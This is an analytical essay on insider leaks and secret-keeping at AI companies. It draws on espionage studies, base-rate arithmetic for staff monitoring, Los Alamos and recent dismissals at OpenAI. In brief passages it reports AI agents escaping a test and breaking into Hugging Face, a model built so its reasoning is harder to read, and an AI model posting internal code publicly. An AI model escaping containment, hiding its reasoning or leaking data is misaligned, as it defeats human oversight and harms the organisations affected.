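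Herbig gives two possible causes for the increase. Travel and communication have become easier, which helps people keep up foreign ties, and more people with such ties hold sensitive jobs. She also notes that the data cover more kinds of offence than before. Traditional espionage, in which someone passes government secrets to a foreign state, made up about 95% of cases in the two earlier groups and 78% in the latest one. The rest were offences such as leaks to the press, illegal exports and theft of trade secrets. Part of the shift in motives may therefore reflect what prosecutors chose to pursue.

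Of the 67 people who began after 1989, 45 had more than one motive. Money played some part for 37 of them and divided loyalties for 30. Herbig's summary puts money at only 28% for this group, but that is its share of all the motives her team recorded, not the share of people it motivated.

People can leak secrets for several reasons at once, as Gregg Bergersen, a weapons analyst at the Pentagon, did. He was thinking of leaving the government and hoped for a well-paid consulting job. Tai Shen Kuo, a businessman secretly working for China, befriended him, paid for gambling trips to Las Vegas and promised him a partnership in a new defence company. Bergersen gave Kuo secret information about American arms sales to Taiwan, believing it was going to Taiwan's government. Herbig lists his main motive as money, followed by a wish to please a generous friend and the hope of a better career.

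Money can also matter because it seems to prove a person's worth. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to the Soviet Union, initially wanted $50,000 to pay his debts. He later said the money had mattered because it showed he was not a failure.

Few people earned much from spying. Among those who began after 1989 and whose payments are known, 34 out of 50 received nothing. Across all three periods, about half of the unpaid spies were caught before they could pass anything on, and only about a quarter acted from conviction or loyalty and sought no payment, so going unpaid doesn't show that a spy had no interest in money.

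### From private trouble to a hostile act

A list of motives doesn't explain why one employee with debts becomes a spy while thousands of others don't. Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (2015), try to explain this by describing how risk builds up over time. Shaw, a clinical psychologist, had also worked on the CERT study. Their "critical path" has four elements, which tend to appear in roughly this order:

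1. A person brings vulnerabilities to the job. These may include a drinking problem, difficulty getting on with others, a history of breaking rules, or ties to people with hostile or competing interests.
2. Stress adds to them. A parent dies, debts mount up, or a manager gives a bad review.
3. The person begins to behave in ways that worry colleagues, for example by missing work, picking arguments or ignoring security rules.
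4. The employer responds badly. Managers may fail to notice, fail to investigate properly, or punish the person in a way that makes matters worse.

Thomas Dolce, a civilian US Army employee who spied, described a period of stress. His mother died suddenly, and about a year later his wife was diagnosed with cancer. He did most of his spying in the three years before his wife died.

Shaw and Sellers cite several earlier studies. In one, 20 of 24 convicted American spies had problems with alcohol. In a 2010 study, 92% of the insiders had at least one bad experience at work, such as a poor review or a conflict with a colleague, before they gave protected information to a foreign government. In a study of attacks on computer systems, employers had already noticed worrying behaviour in 80% of the offenders.

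The 92% figure can't show that bad experiences at work make spying more likely unless it is compared with the rate among honest employees. Over several years, most honest employees could easily have had such an experience too.

The fourth element, the employer's response, is the most practical because the employer controls it. Shaw and Sellers describe a company that dismissed its chief information officer for using his position to read executives' messages. Several years later he launched hacking attacks on the company, and after his arrest he said he did it because security staff had treated him in a rude and humiliating way. In one study they cite, dismissed employees carried out more than 80% of the acts of sabotage.

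Dismissal may be an even weaker remedy when the secret is an idea, because the researcher still knows it and may now have a grievance.

Shaw and Sellers also stress that very few employees show all four elements, and that good management or other help can take even them off the path. Colleagues may see trouble early but keep quiet because they don't want to ruin someone's career. They have less reason to stay silent if their employer responds to reports by offering help.

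The critical path model seems to fit spies and saboteurs better than it fits an engineer who copies a folder before starting a new job. Shaw and Sellers write that "normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts", which is hard to reconcile with the CERT cases. Many of those thieves showed no sign of dissatisfaction, took their own work and made no effort to hide it. Researchers and security staff have been developing the model for about 20 years, according to CREST's *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security*.

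### What a record of caught people can't show

All these studies are based on people who were caught. CERT's sample includes only thefts that were discovered, prosecuted and publicly documented in enough detail, so it leaves out those that companies dealt with quietly. Herbig accepts that there are more spies than the 209 in her study, because some cases never became public and others haven't been discovered.

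This affects what these studies show about insiders' behaviour, as well as how many cases they count. Copying 10,000 files leaves records that investigators can find and show to a jury, while explaining a method over lunch usually leaves none. Careful thieves are also harder to catch than careless ones, so the thieves in these studies may be more impulsive or more troubled than thieves in general.

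The studies also lack comparison groups of similar employees who did nothing wrong. CERT could compare intellectual-property thieves with other offenders in its collection, but not with the far larger number of people who changed jobs and took nothing. Moore and colleagues say that nobody can generalise from their 48 cases with any confidence.

The drinking figure shows why this matters. Suppose a company has 2,000 staff, including four thieves who are as likely to have alcohol problems as the 24 spies were. If one in ten of the other employees has such problems, about 200 honest employees would have them, along with three or four thieves. An employee with a drinking problem would then have about a 1 in 60 chance of being a thief, even though most of the thieves drink too much.

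Researchers could do better by assessing employees in advance and then waiting to see who steals. Moore and colleagues expect this will always be difficult because theft is rare. If two people in every thousand were thieves, a study of 10,000 employees would include only about 20 thieves, and the researchers would still have to catch them.

### Four thieves among 2,000 staff

The same arithmetic limits any system that looks for suspicious behaviour. If the company with 2,000 staff and four thieves installed software that flags 90% of thieves and only 1% of everyone else, it would flag three or four thieves and about 20 honest people.

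In general, if a fraction *r* of staff are thieves, and the software flags a fraction *s* of thieves and a fraction *f* of honest staff, the chance that a flagged person is a thief is

*sr* / (*sr* + *f*(1 − *r*))

Here *r* is 0.002, *s* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.01, which gives about 15%. The next table shows how that percentage changes when the software is better or worse. The figures are invented because nobody knows the real ones for an AI company.

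| Thieves flagged | Honest staff flagged | Honest people under suspicion | Chance that a flagged person is a thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 20 | 15% |
| 100% | 1% | 20 | 17% |
| 90% | 5% | 100 | 3% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 2 | 64% |

Catching every thief hardly improves the result, but cutting false alarms by 90% improves it a great deal. Reducing false alarms may be difficult in a research laboratory, where good work often involves opening unfamiliar code, moving large files and working at odd hours.

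If the software reassesses employees every month and its errors are random, it will wrongly flag about 11% of honest employees, or nearly 230 people, at least once in a year. In practice, the same people might be flagged repeatedly because their work is unusual, which would be worse for them but would affect fewer staff.

Monitoring is still useful, because a flag raises the chance that someone is a thief from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 7. That is enough to justify a closer look but not an accusation. If a second check were equally accurate and made unrelated mistakes, about 94% of the people who failed both would be thieves. If both checks reacted to late-night downloads, they would make many of the same mistakes, so the second would add much less.

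A company can also focus on departing staff, among whom theft is more common. Suppose that 200 of the 2,000 staff leave in a year, and that thieves follow the timing in the CERT cases, so that about two of the four steal in their last month. Software that checked only departing staff would flag about two thieves and two honest people. Half of its alarms would be correct, but it would miss the other two thieves. Departing staff may also have innocent reasons to copy files, such as handing over their work, which would cause more false alarms.

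How the company treats the people it flags matters as much as the software. If it suspends or interrogates them, it will do so to several honest people for each thief, and their colleagues will hear about it. Shaw and Sellers's account suggests that such treatment can create the grievances it was meant to detect. It could also make employees less willing to report what they see, which would matter because colleagues uncovered many of the CERT thefts.

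Investigating a flagged employee risks more harm in an organisation that relies on a shared mission, because it asks staff to keep secrets out of trust. A quiet check of computer records by someone outside the employee's team would do less harm than an interview. Telling all staff in advance what the organisation monitors, and what happens when someone is flagged, would help them see a check as routine.

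### What should apply to AI researchers

The link between theft and departure is the finding most likely to hold at AI companies, because their researchers often move between a small number of competitors. It somewhat supports the idea that a shared mission protects secrets by keeping people in their jobs. It also suggests that employers should pay attention when someone starts looking for another job, since half of the CERT thieves planned their theft more than a month before leaving.

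AI researchers probably also feel that their work belongs to them. They often invent the methods they work on, and many come from universities, where scientists expect credit for their ideas and carry them from one post to the next. Clear advice on what people may take might deter someone who copies files just in case. It would do less to stop someone who has already agreed to build a competing product, and 44% of the CERT thieves ignored agreements they had signed.

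High pay weakens financial motives. None of the Americans who began spying after 1989 is known to have received a million dollars, and only three received more than $100,000. Such sums would tempt few well-paid researchers, although a state or a competitor could offer far more for a valuable training method. High pay also does little to satisfy someone who feels overlooked, and a rival can use it to obtain knowledge legally by hiring the person who has it.

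The findings about divided loyalties need the most care. A quarter of the CERT thefts were meant to help a foreign company or government, and AI companies recruit from all over the world. If a third of a company's 2,000 staff have close foreign ties, that group has more than 600 people, and over 99% of them would be innocent even if it included all four thieves. Treating foreign ties as grounds for suspicion would offend hundreds of loyal employees and reveal very little about who is likely to steal.

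The research is least useful on knowledge that people carry in memory. Among spies who began after 1989, memory accounted for 15 of the 106 known ways in which they carried information, and electronic files for 30. Among those who began before 1980, memory accounted for 4 of 73. Memory is probably more important in AI research, because a valuable idea can be so short. An employee who remembers a method does not need to download anything in their last month at work, so software that looks for unusual downloads will not detect the loss.

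The CERT cases exclude careless talk by design, and the espionage records contain almost none, since the people in them generally meant to pass on what they knew. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report concern about careless talk, but prosecution records cannot test that concern because a researcher who says too much at a party has usually committed no crime that anyone would prosecute.

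## Whether commitment to a mission reduces leaks

The claim that committed staff keep secrets can refer to any of four attachments. An employee may care about the mission, about the organisation's success even if its purpose changes, or about colleagues she does not want to let down. Or she may believe on principle, as many scientists do, that knowledge should be shared.

These attachments rarely conflict until something goes wrong, so on an ordinary day it is hard to tell which one is keeping someone quiet. Suppose a company founded to make AI safe finds that its new model sometimes hides what it is doing, and managers decide to release it without saying so. Loyalty to the company is a reason to keep quiet, as is loyalty to colleagues unless they object too. Belief in openness is a reason to publish. Commitment to the mission could lead either way. An employee might stay silent because she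 thinks the company still does more good than its rivals, or speak out because the company was founded to prevent releases like this one.

### What each attachment should do

Each attachment should affect some kinds of leak more than others. These are predictions, not findings:

| Attachment to | Careless talk | Taking secrets to a new job | Selling secrets | Disclosure for reasons of conscience |
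|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mission | Less, except among people who share it | Less, unless a rival seems to serve it better | Less | More, if the organisation seems to betray it |
| The organisation | Less | Less | Less | Less |
| Colleagues | Less to outsiders, more inside the company | Less, unless the team leaves together | Less | Depends on whether colleagues object too |
| Openness | More | More | Little effect | More |

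A researcher who fears the misuse of a method has reason to be careful what she says about it. But researchers who worry about AI safety often have friends at other companies and non-profits who share the worry, and they may trust these friends more than strangers and tell them more.

If committed staff change jobs less often, they should also take fewer secrets to new employers. But those who leave because they think a competitor serves the mission better may feel it is right to use their knowledge there.

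Employees committed to the mission should also be less tempted by money. A recruiter could get round this by pretending to share their cause, much as the Pentagon analyst Gregg Bergersen believed that the secrets he gave to a Chinese agent were going to Taiwan.

Disclosure for reasons of conscience is the exception, because there the effect of commitment depends on whether the person still trusts the organisation.

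Suppose, as an invented example, that a company expects 2.95 leaks a year, of which 2 are careless, 0.8 come from people changing jobs, 0.05 from people paid to leak and 0.1 from people acting on conscience. Strong commitment halves the first three and doubles the last, cutting the total to about 1.6. If staff then lost faith in the company's leaders, leaks for reasons of conscience would have to reach about 1.5 a year, fifteen times their original rate, before the total exceeded 2.95. These totals don't show that the company would also lose fewer training methods and more of its plans and safety results.

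### Research on employees' sense of duty

No published study seems to compare leaks from mission-led research teams with leaks from teams that favour openness. In the closest research, employees report how they feel about confidentiality rules and whether they follow them.

*Should I Keep a Secret?* (Hannah, 2005) surveyed 111 employees of two high-technology companies about how strongly they felt obliged to protect trade secrets. It distinguished access restrictions, which control who can reach a secret, from handling procedures, which tell people what to do with a secret they already have. Employees who were more familiar with the access restrictions felt less obliged to protect secrets, while those more familiar with the handling procedures felt more obliged. Both relationships varied with how strictly employees thought the company enforced the rules.

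One possible explanation is that access restrictions suggest distrust, while handling procedures treat employees as responsible for the secret. If so, compartmentalisation could weaken the sense of duty that a mission is supposed to create. The survey can't establish this, because Hannah measured feelings at only one time and did not count leaks. People who already felt little duty might have run into the restrictions more often. Even if the effect is real, it would have to be very large to cancel the benefit of restricting access. Under the simple model above, a tenfold cut in the number of people who know a secret still helps unless the remaining people become ten times more likely to disclose it.

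Hannah and Robertson (2015), in *Why and How Do Employees Break and Bend Confidential Information Protection Rules?*, studied what people do when such rules get in their way. They interviewed 55 employees of two technology companies, which they called Scientific and Technical. Scientific, which had grown out of a university laboratory, had about 40 staff, and Technical had about 400.

Technical had recently found that someone was copying files from its secure areas. Any employee had been able to open any file in its document system, but the company had since restricted access to people on the relevant project. It had also banned USB drives, but many staff ignored the ban because they had large files to move and some computers weren't on the network. Others emailed restricted documents to colleagues who hadn't gone through the approval steps. Some said they trusted their co-workers not to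 harm the company, so attachment to colleagues helped secrets spread inside Technical.

Staff often gave outsiders partial answers. They would say what the technology did but not how, or show a graph without its labels. They thought this protected the company because the valuable information in their field was in the details. The same habit could do more harm in AI research, where a competitor may most want to know whether an approach works at all.

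At Scientific, the main grievance was a new restriction on publishing. Several researchers had come from universities and expected to keep publishing, and one said, "The definition of a scientist: it's publication." Although they valued openness, none of them tried to publish in secret. They complained and signed a letter, and former colleagues said two people left over the rule. Hannah and Robertson think the researchers obeyed partly because nobody can publish a paper covertly, so the case is weak evidence of what such people would do in conversation. The researchers also objected on practical grounds. Scientific held back one theorist's result for eight months, and when it released the result, an outside academic quickly found a serious problem with it.

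Staff tolerated inconvenient rules more readily when they saw why the information needed protection, respected whoever had made the rule, and expected the company to enforce it. One employee at Technical accepted the new access limits because he believed a former employee had caused the earlier leak. This supports the idea that people guard a secret better when they accept the reason for it. However, his reason was a threat to the company's business, and the interviews did not test whether a larger social purpose would work better.

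In their 2019 meta-analysis, *Seeing the Forest and the Trees*, Cram, D'Arcy and Proudfoot pooled the results of 95 papers on why employees follow information-security policies and sorted 401 possible influences into 17 categories. Their earlier meta-analysis of 25 studies, a 2017 conference paper with the same title, found that employees' own attitudes, norms and beliefs were important, and that rewards and punishments had a relatively weak link with compliance.

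Research linking employees' approval of security policies to compliance offers some support for relying on conviction, but it is mostly based on what employees say they do or intend to do, often about passwords and similar routines. Someone who approves of a policy will probably say that she follows it, which makes the link look stronger than it is. Believing in a policy is also different from believing in a mission, since a researcher could care a great deal about safe AI and still think her employer's rules are pointless.

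The same gap between intention and action affects research on whistleblowing. *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) combined 193 correlations from 26 samples, covering 18,781 people. Personal traits and circumstances were better predictors of whether people said they would report wrongdoing than of whether they did. A survey in which committed AI researchers promised to speak out would therefore be a poor guide to how many would. Research on commitment at work is also usually about commitment to an employer. According to the predictions above, such commitment should discourage disclosure to outsiders, while commitment to a mission could encourage it.

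*An Examination of the Factors that Influence Whether Newcomers Protect or Share Secrets of their Former Employers* (Hannah, 2007) found that people were more likely to share an old employer's secrets if they felt more obliged to the new employer and identified with it more. When their ties to the two employers were about equally strong, they might share information in a way that let them feel they had been fair to both. A researcher who changes companies for the sake of the mission is likely to identify with the new one, so the commitment that made her discreet in her old job could make her more willing to share its secrets after she leaves.

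Managers also influence how staff see secrecy. According to *Listen Do You Want to Know a Secret*, a strategy+business summary of management research, employees often find secrecy rules confusing or heavy-handed. Supervisors therefore need to present secrecy as central to the firm's strategy, like safety or ethics. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't show how many leaks such a culture prevents.

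### Los Alamos

The best-known test of whether a shared purpose reduces leaks is the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where scientists designed the first atomic bombs between 1943 and 1945. Many had fled Europe, and many feared Germany would build a bomb first.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted each person to know only what the job required. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, thought the design problems were too closely connected for that. Groves reluctantly let him run the laboratory differently from the rest of the project. New scientists heard lectures that explained the whole problem, and scientific staff could attend a regular colloquium where groups described their progress.

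The freedom applied only inside the fence. Guards controlled the gates and censors read the mail. Staff could not tell their relatives where they lived or what they did, and the army restricted travel. Edward Condon, one of the laboratory's senior physicists, resigned after about six weeks, largely because he found the security rules oppressive.

At least four people at Los Alamos gave secrets to the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who had fled from the Nazis to Britain, arrived in August 1944 and worked on the theory of the plutonium bomb. He passed detailed information to a courier in 1945. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, contacted Soviet intelligence on his own initiative in October 1944, when he had just turned 19. He wrote in 1997 that he had thought an American monopoly on atomic weapons would be dangerous. David Greenglass, an army machinist,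 supplied sketches after his wife and his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, recruited him. Historians publicly identified the fourth, the engineer Oscar Seborer, only in 2019.

Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, who passed atomic bomb secrets from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union, did not act mainly for money. Both could have supported the laboratory's immediate purpose, defeating Germany, while disagreeing with its sponsors about who should have the bomb afterwards. Giving the design to a wartime ally may have seemed to them consistent with the purpose they shared with their colleagues. An AI company could have a similar problem if employees who all want AI to benefit humanity disagree about whether one company, or one country, should control it.

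Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project because he believed it was needed to deter a German bomb. When he learned in late 1944 that Germany no longer had a serious programme, he lost faith in the work and left. He agreed not to tell his colleagues why, and he didn't give the project's secrets to anyone.

Los Alamos also shows that a low rate of disclosure gives little security when thousands of people work on a secret. If we assume, in round figures, 3,000 staff over two years, four disclosers amount to about 0.07% of staff a year, which is very reliable by most standards. Yet the Soviet Union obtained the plutonium design and copied it closely for its first bomb. Open discussion within the laboratory may have let each spy learn more, although Fuchs would have learned a great deal from his own work even under stricter rules.

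Los Alamos alone can't show whether shared purpose reduced leaks, because censors and guards were also at work and nobody can rerun the project with less committed scientists. Fuchs had been passing secrets since 1941, so he was already a spy when the British and American authorities failed to keep him out. His case does show that sincere belief in a cause can lead a well-trusted member of a team to give away its most important secret. Compartmentalised sites weren't safe either. George Koval, a Soviet agent, worked at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where most employees didn't know what they were producing, but his job monitoring radiation took him into many parts of the plant.

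### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

Suspected leakers at AI companies have rarely been named in public disputes. In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, citing the technology news site The Information, reported that the company had carried out an internal investigation. Futurism's *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information* noted that the news of the dismissals was itself based on a leak. It was unclear what the two had allegedly leaked.

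Aschenbrenner gave his account that June in an interview with Patel, which Mowshowitz summarised in *OpenAI #8*. He said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI needed to protect its weights and algorithmic secrets from espionage, especially by the Chinese Communist Party. After what he called a major security incident, he shared the memo with the board. The human resources department gave him a formal warning and, by his account, called his concern about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive. He said the company later told him the memo was why it dismissed him instead of giving him another warning.

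The alleged leak was a different document, a brainstorming paper on safety and security that Aschenbrenner had sent to some outside researchers for comments several months earlier. He said this was normal at OpenAI and that he had first removed anything sensitive. When he asked what in the paper was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028.

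OpenAI told the *New York Times* in July 2024 that the concerns he raised in the memo had not led to his departure. It also rejected his description of its security, and said it had dealt with the incident and told the board about it before he joined.

The public can't settle this disagreement, because OpenAI hasn't released the documents or the findings of its investigation. By his own account, though, Aschenbrenner decided for himself which parts of a document outsiders could safely see, and OpenAI disagreed about one of them. Hannah and Robertson would recognise this behaviour. Aschenbrenner later published one of the best-known arguments for tighter secrecy, so people can care strongly about protecting secrets and still disagree with their employer about what counts as one.

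### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI's next dispute of this kind involved Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Two events came before it. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and Korbak was its technical contact. Then, on 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more capable but revealed less of its reasoning.

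The three had been arguing inside the company for keeping that reasoning visible. Balesni had helped write a proposal that AI companies avoid designs that prevent people from reading a model's working notes. He said he had removed company secrets from it and had permission to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher then at the non-profit Redwood Research, who had drafted a similar proposal.

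The fullest account of the investigation is Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which reprints a *Wall Street Journal* report. OpenAI suspected the three researchers of telling an outside safety researcher about its model designs. In September, security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had sent that person disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. About a week later, OpenAI dismissed them in separate meetings held at the same time.

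| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The three mishandled sensitive information and broke company policies | OpenAI, on the record; the three deny sharing confidential information |
| They gave confidential information to an outside safety organisation | Unnamed people who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal* |
| OpenAI did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns | OpenAI, on the record; the three dispute it |
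| Investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker | Balesni; Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to reporters |
| Disappearing messages were a reason for the dismissals | Balesni and Korbak; OpenAI says Signal wasn't approved but wasn't the only reason |
| What the information was, and who received it | Not disclosed |

OpenAI did not name the three fired employees in its first statement, on 1 October. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, their names came from the *Wall Street Journal*. The newspaper cited "people familiar with the matter" for the claim that they had passed information to a safety organisation, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

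Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that each of the three described a different explanation from the company. Korbak said it objected to how he had communicated with METR, and wrote that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni said he was told he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, with the implication that he had leaked intellectual property. Wang said she was told it was because she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, she had asked the company to remove it, and when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it within minutes. An OpenAI spokeswoman later said the access itself was not the problem, but did not say what was.

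On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board and its safety committees. They warned that the dismissals were making other staff afraid to speak, and that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access. They also asked the company to set out clearly how employees may work with such organisations.

OpenAI replied the next day. Its research leaders said in a note, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and was very forgiving of honest mistakes. The company also told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details. It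 did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

The three researchers responded again after the *Wall Street Journal* described the phone checks. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quoted Balesni as partly wishing, after an exhausting summer, that the cause was "just a badly executed investigation". Wang said she feared that employees would now be too frightened to tell auditors what was happening. OpenAI has not so far ended its work with outside auditors, as had been feared. In November, according to Inc. Russia, the company announced a pilot programme that gives METR and three other organisations access to internal systems, although OpenAI can withhold some material to protect security and intellectual property.

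Nobody outside OpenAI can currently tell whether there was a leak or whether any of the three was responsible. The case therefore shouldn't count as an example of committed staff leaking. It also doesn't prove that OpenAI punishes people for their convictions, since the company may have evidence it can't or won't publish.

A count of how many leakers were committed to the mission would be hard to interpret. Safety researchers who care about the mission often work with outside organisations, so they have more opportunities to disclose something and more contacts that can look suspicious. An investigator looking for the source of a leaked safety concern will also start with the people who have voiced it. Both effects would make commitment look more strongly linked to leaking than it is.

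Strong views about the mission are also too common to identify a leaker. Wang was one of nearly 1,400 people who signed a petition asking the US government to slow AI development, and she guessed that the signatories made up 8–10% of staff at the leading companies. If that share applied to OpenAI's roughly 4,500 staff, about 400 would have signed. All three deny leaking, but even if they had all leaked and signed the petition, they would be less than 1% of that group.

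Most people who object for reasons of conscience don't need to reveal technical secrets to make their case. Fortune reported that in 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees asked a federal court to hear their view that the company was betraying the mission that had attracted them. In a 2024 letter that VentureBeat printed in full, current and former staff of several AI companies asked for the right to warn the public about risks while still protecting trade secrets. It is harder to warn of a danger without revealing technical secrets when the danger is the design itself, as critics say of Astra's less readable reasoning.

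### Staff retention

If a mission protects secrets partly by keeping people in their jobs, mission-led companies should lose fewer staff. The venture capital firm SignalFire published figures in 2025 that seem consistent with this. Two-year retention was 80% at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

The two main reports of these figures differ on which employees SignalFire counted. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, described them as those hired over the last two years. Jackson (2025), in *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta*, described them as those hired between 2021 and early 2023 who were still there two years later. The second description fits a measure of two-year retention better.

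Even if Anthropic's figure is right, it rests on a small group, because the whole company had only about 150 people in mid-2023. With 150 people, chance alone could move the result by about six percentage points either way, so the two-point lead over Google DeepMind is too small to be meaningful. The 13-point lead over OpenAI is harder to attribute to chance. It would mean that 20 of every 100 recruits left within two years instead of 33, or about 40% fewer people who could take fresh knowledge elsewhere.

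Amodei credits the mission for Anthropic's retention of around 80% of its staff. Jackson quoted him as saying that Meta, which was offering AI researchers enormous salaries, was trying to buy "alignment with the mission", which he said could not be bought. But Anthropic was also growing quickly, its models were popular with programmers, and early employees held shares that were rising in value. Google DeepMind kept nearly the same proportion of staff, and Nolan reported that its contracts barred some researchers from joining a rival for six to twelve months while it continued to pay them. Retention at this level therefore doesn't require an unusual sense of mission.

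A strong mission at one company could increase the movement of ideas across the industry by attracting people from competitors. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and almost eleven times more likely to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's safety research, moved to Anthropic in 2024 after criticising OpenAI's priorities. If Anthropic's mission attracts such people, it may help the company keep its own secrets and also bring in people who know a good deal about its competitors' work.

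### Comparing one company with another

It would be tempting to count the leaks at each company and credit the one with the fewest with the strongest culture. Several differences would spoil the comparison, even if the counts were complete:

- Size. If each employee is equally likely to leak, a company with three times the staff will have about three times the leaks.
- Age. An older company has more former employees who could leak.
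- Press interest. Reporters have followed OpenAI closely since ChatGPT. A small leak there becomes a story, while a similar leak at a little-known company may never appear in print.
- Access rules. Companies differ in how many people know each method.

Dividing leaks by the number of staff would roughly correct for company size. Correcting for access rules is much harder, because a company that takes AI risk seriously has reasons both to hire committed people and to restrict what they know. Anthropic has done both since at least 2023, so it would be unclear which measure was responsible for a good record there. It doesn't seem to rely on commitment alone. When it agreed in October 2026 to give METR's staff access similar to employees', it told its staff to share information with them but excluded some categories, including model architectures, because of the high risk that these would leak.

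## How long secrets have held at AI companies

Anthropic had some reason to keep its model architectures from METR's staff. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's architecture when it released the model in March 2023, but within four months a detailed description was on sale in a newsletter.

The fact that a secret method works and the recipe for it can get out at different times. The recipe is the steps and settings that let someone else use the method without repeating the experiments. Companies often reveal that a method works by releasing a product. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues note in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that the release of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, probably helped others build similar models sooner, partly through publicity and partly by revealing how it worked.

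The table lists the best-documented cases. Two of them, an intrusion and a case involving an AI system, are not strictly leaks.

| What was secret | Existed inside by | When and how it got out | What outsiders gained | What came out first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's size and design | August 2022 | June and July 2023, through a podcast and a newsletter | An unconfirmed outline of the model | The fact, when OpenAI released GPT-4 |
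| OpenAI's reasoning research | November 2023 | Press reports from November 2023, then the release of o1 in September 2024 | A direction for research | The fact |
| Technical discussions on an OpenAI staff forum | Early 2023 | Early 2023, through an intruder | Unknown | Unknown |
| Weights of Meta's first Llama model | February 2023 | March 2023, when someone posted them online | A working model | The recipe, in Meta's own paper |
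| Google's designs for AI data centres | May 2022 | Linwei Ding copied them in 2022 and 2023 | Nothing proven, apart from what Ding kept | The recipe |
| xAI's technical files | July 2025 | Xuechen Li allegedly copied them in July 2025 | Nothing shown | The recipe, allegedly |
| Anthropic's draft announcement of Claude Mythos | March 2026 | March 2026, through a badly configured website system | About two weeks' notice of the model | The fact |
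| Source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool | March 2026 | March 2026, through a packaging mistake | Readable code and signs of unreleased features | The fact, since the tool was already on sale |
| Internal coding material at Anthropic | Early 2026 | An AI model posted it on a public page | Unknown | Part of a recipe |
| A technique that makes the reasoning of OpenAI's Astra harder to read | September 2026 | September 2026, through a press report | Knowledge that OpenAI used it | The fact |

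The press mostly obtained facts, while the two departing engineers took, or allegedly took, documents. This may be because a source can tell a reporter about a project in one phone call, whereas someone building a competing product needs the details. But the pattern could also reflect which cases become known, since conversations rarely leave evidence for a court.

### GPT-4's design

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. On 20 June 2023, three months after its release, the programmer George Hotz described it on a podcast as eight models of 220 billion parameters (learned numbers) each. He said they formed a "mixture of experts", a design in which each piece of text passes through only part of the model. Soumith Chintala, then a researcher at Meta, replied that he might have heard the same, and that people passed this information around but didn't want to say it out loud.

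On 10 July the research firm SemiAnalysis gave a fuller account, describing 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, about 13 trillion units of training text and a training cost of roughly $63 million. The two accounts differ on how the model is divided, but their totals are close, at 1.76 and 1.78 trillion parameters. That makes the total more believable, unless both accounts came from the same source.

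OpenAI has never confirmed any of this. If the accounts are roughly right, the design stayed secret from the public for about ten months after training ended. Chintala's remark suggests that some researchers at other companies heard about it sooner, through careless, unrecorded conversations.

It is hard to say what competitors gained from learning that OpenAI had relied on a mixture-of-experts design for its most important model, and at what scale. Google researchers had published such models years before, so the basic method was already public. But the information would have been useful to a competitor deciding whether to risk a large training run on the same design.

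### From Q* to a published recipe

In November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman, Reuters reported on an internal project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"). According to the report, the system could solve school-level mathematics problems, and some researchers had written to the board about its dangers. A source told The Verge that the board had never received such a letter. When The Verge asked Altman about the project a week later, he wouldn't discuss it but called the report an "unfortunate leak".

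If the account of the letter is right, concern about safety may have been one motive for the disclosure. The sources were anonymous and spoke during a struggle over who would run the company, so other motives are just as plausible.

The reports contained almost nothing about the method. Many outsiders guessed from the name Q* that it combined Q-learning, a way of learning from rewards, with A*, a procedure for searching possible routes. In July 2024 Reuters reported that the project had a new name, Strawberry. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a reasoning model.

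OpenAI disclosed a small part of how it built o1. It said it had trained the model through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives rewards for good results, and showed that the model improved with more training and more time to think. It hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek published a detailed recipe along with the weights of its own reasoning model, R1. The core of the method is fairly simple:

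1. Give the model problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming tasks.
2. Have it attempt each problem several times.
3. Score every attempt, mainly on whether the answer is right.
4. Adjust the model towards the attempts that scored above the group's average.

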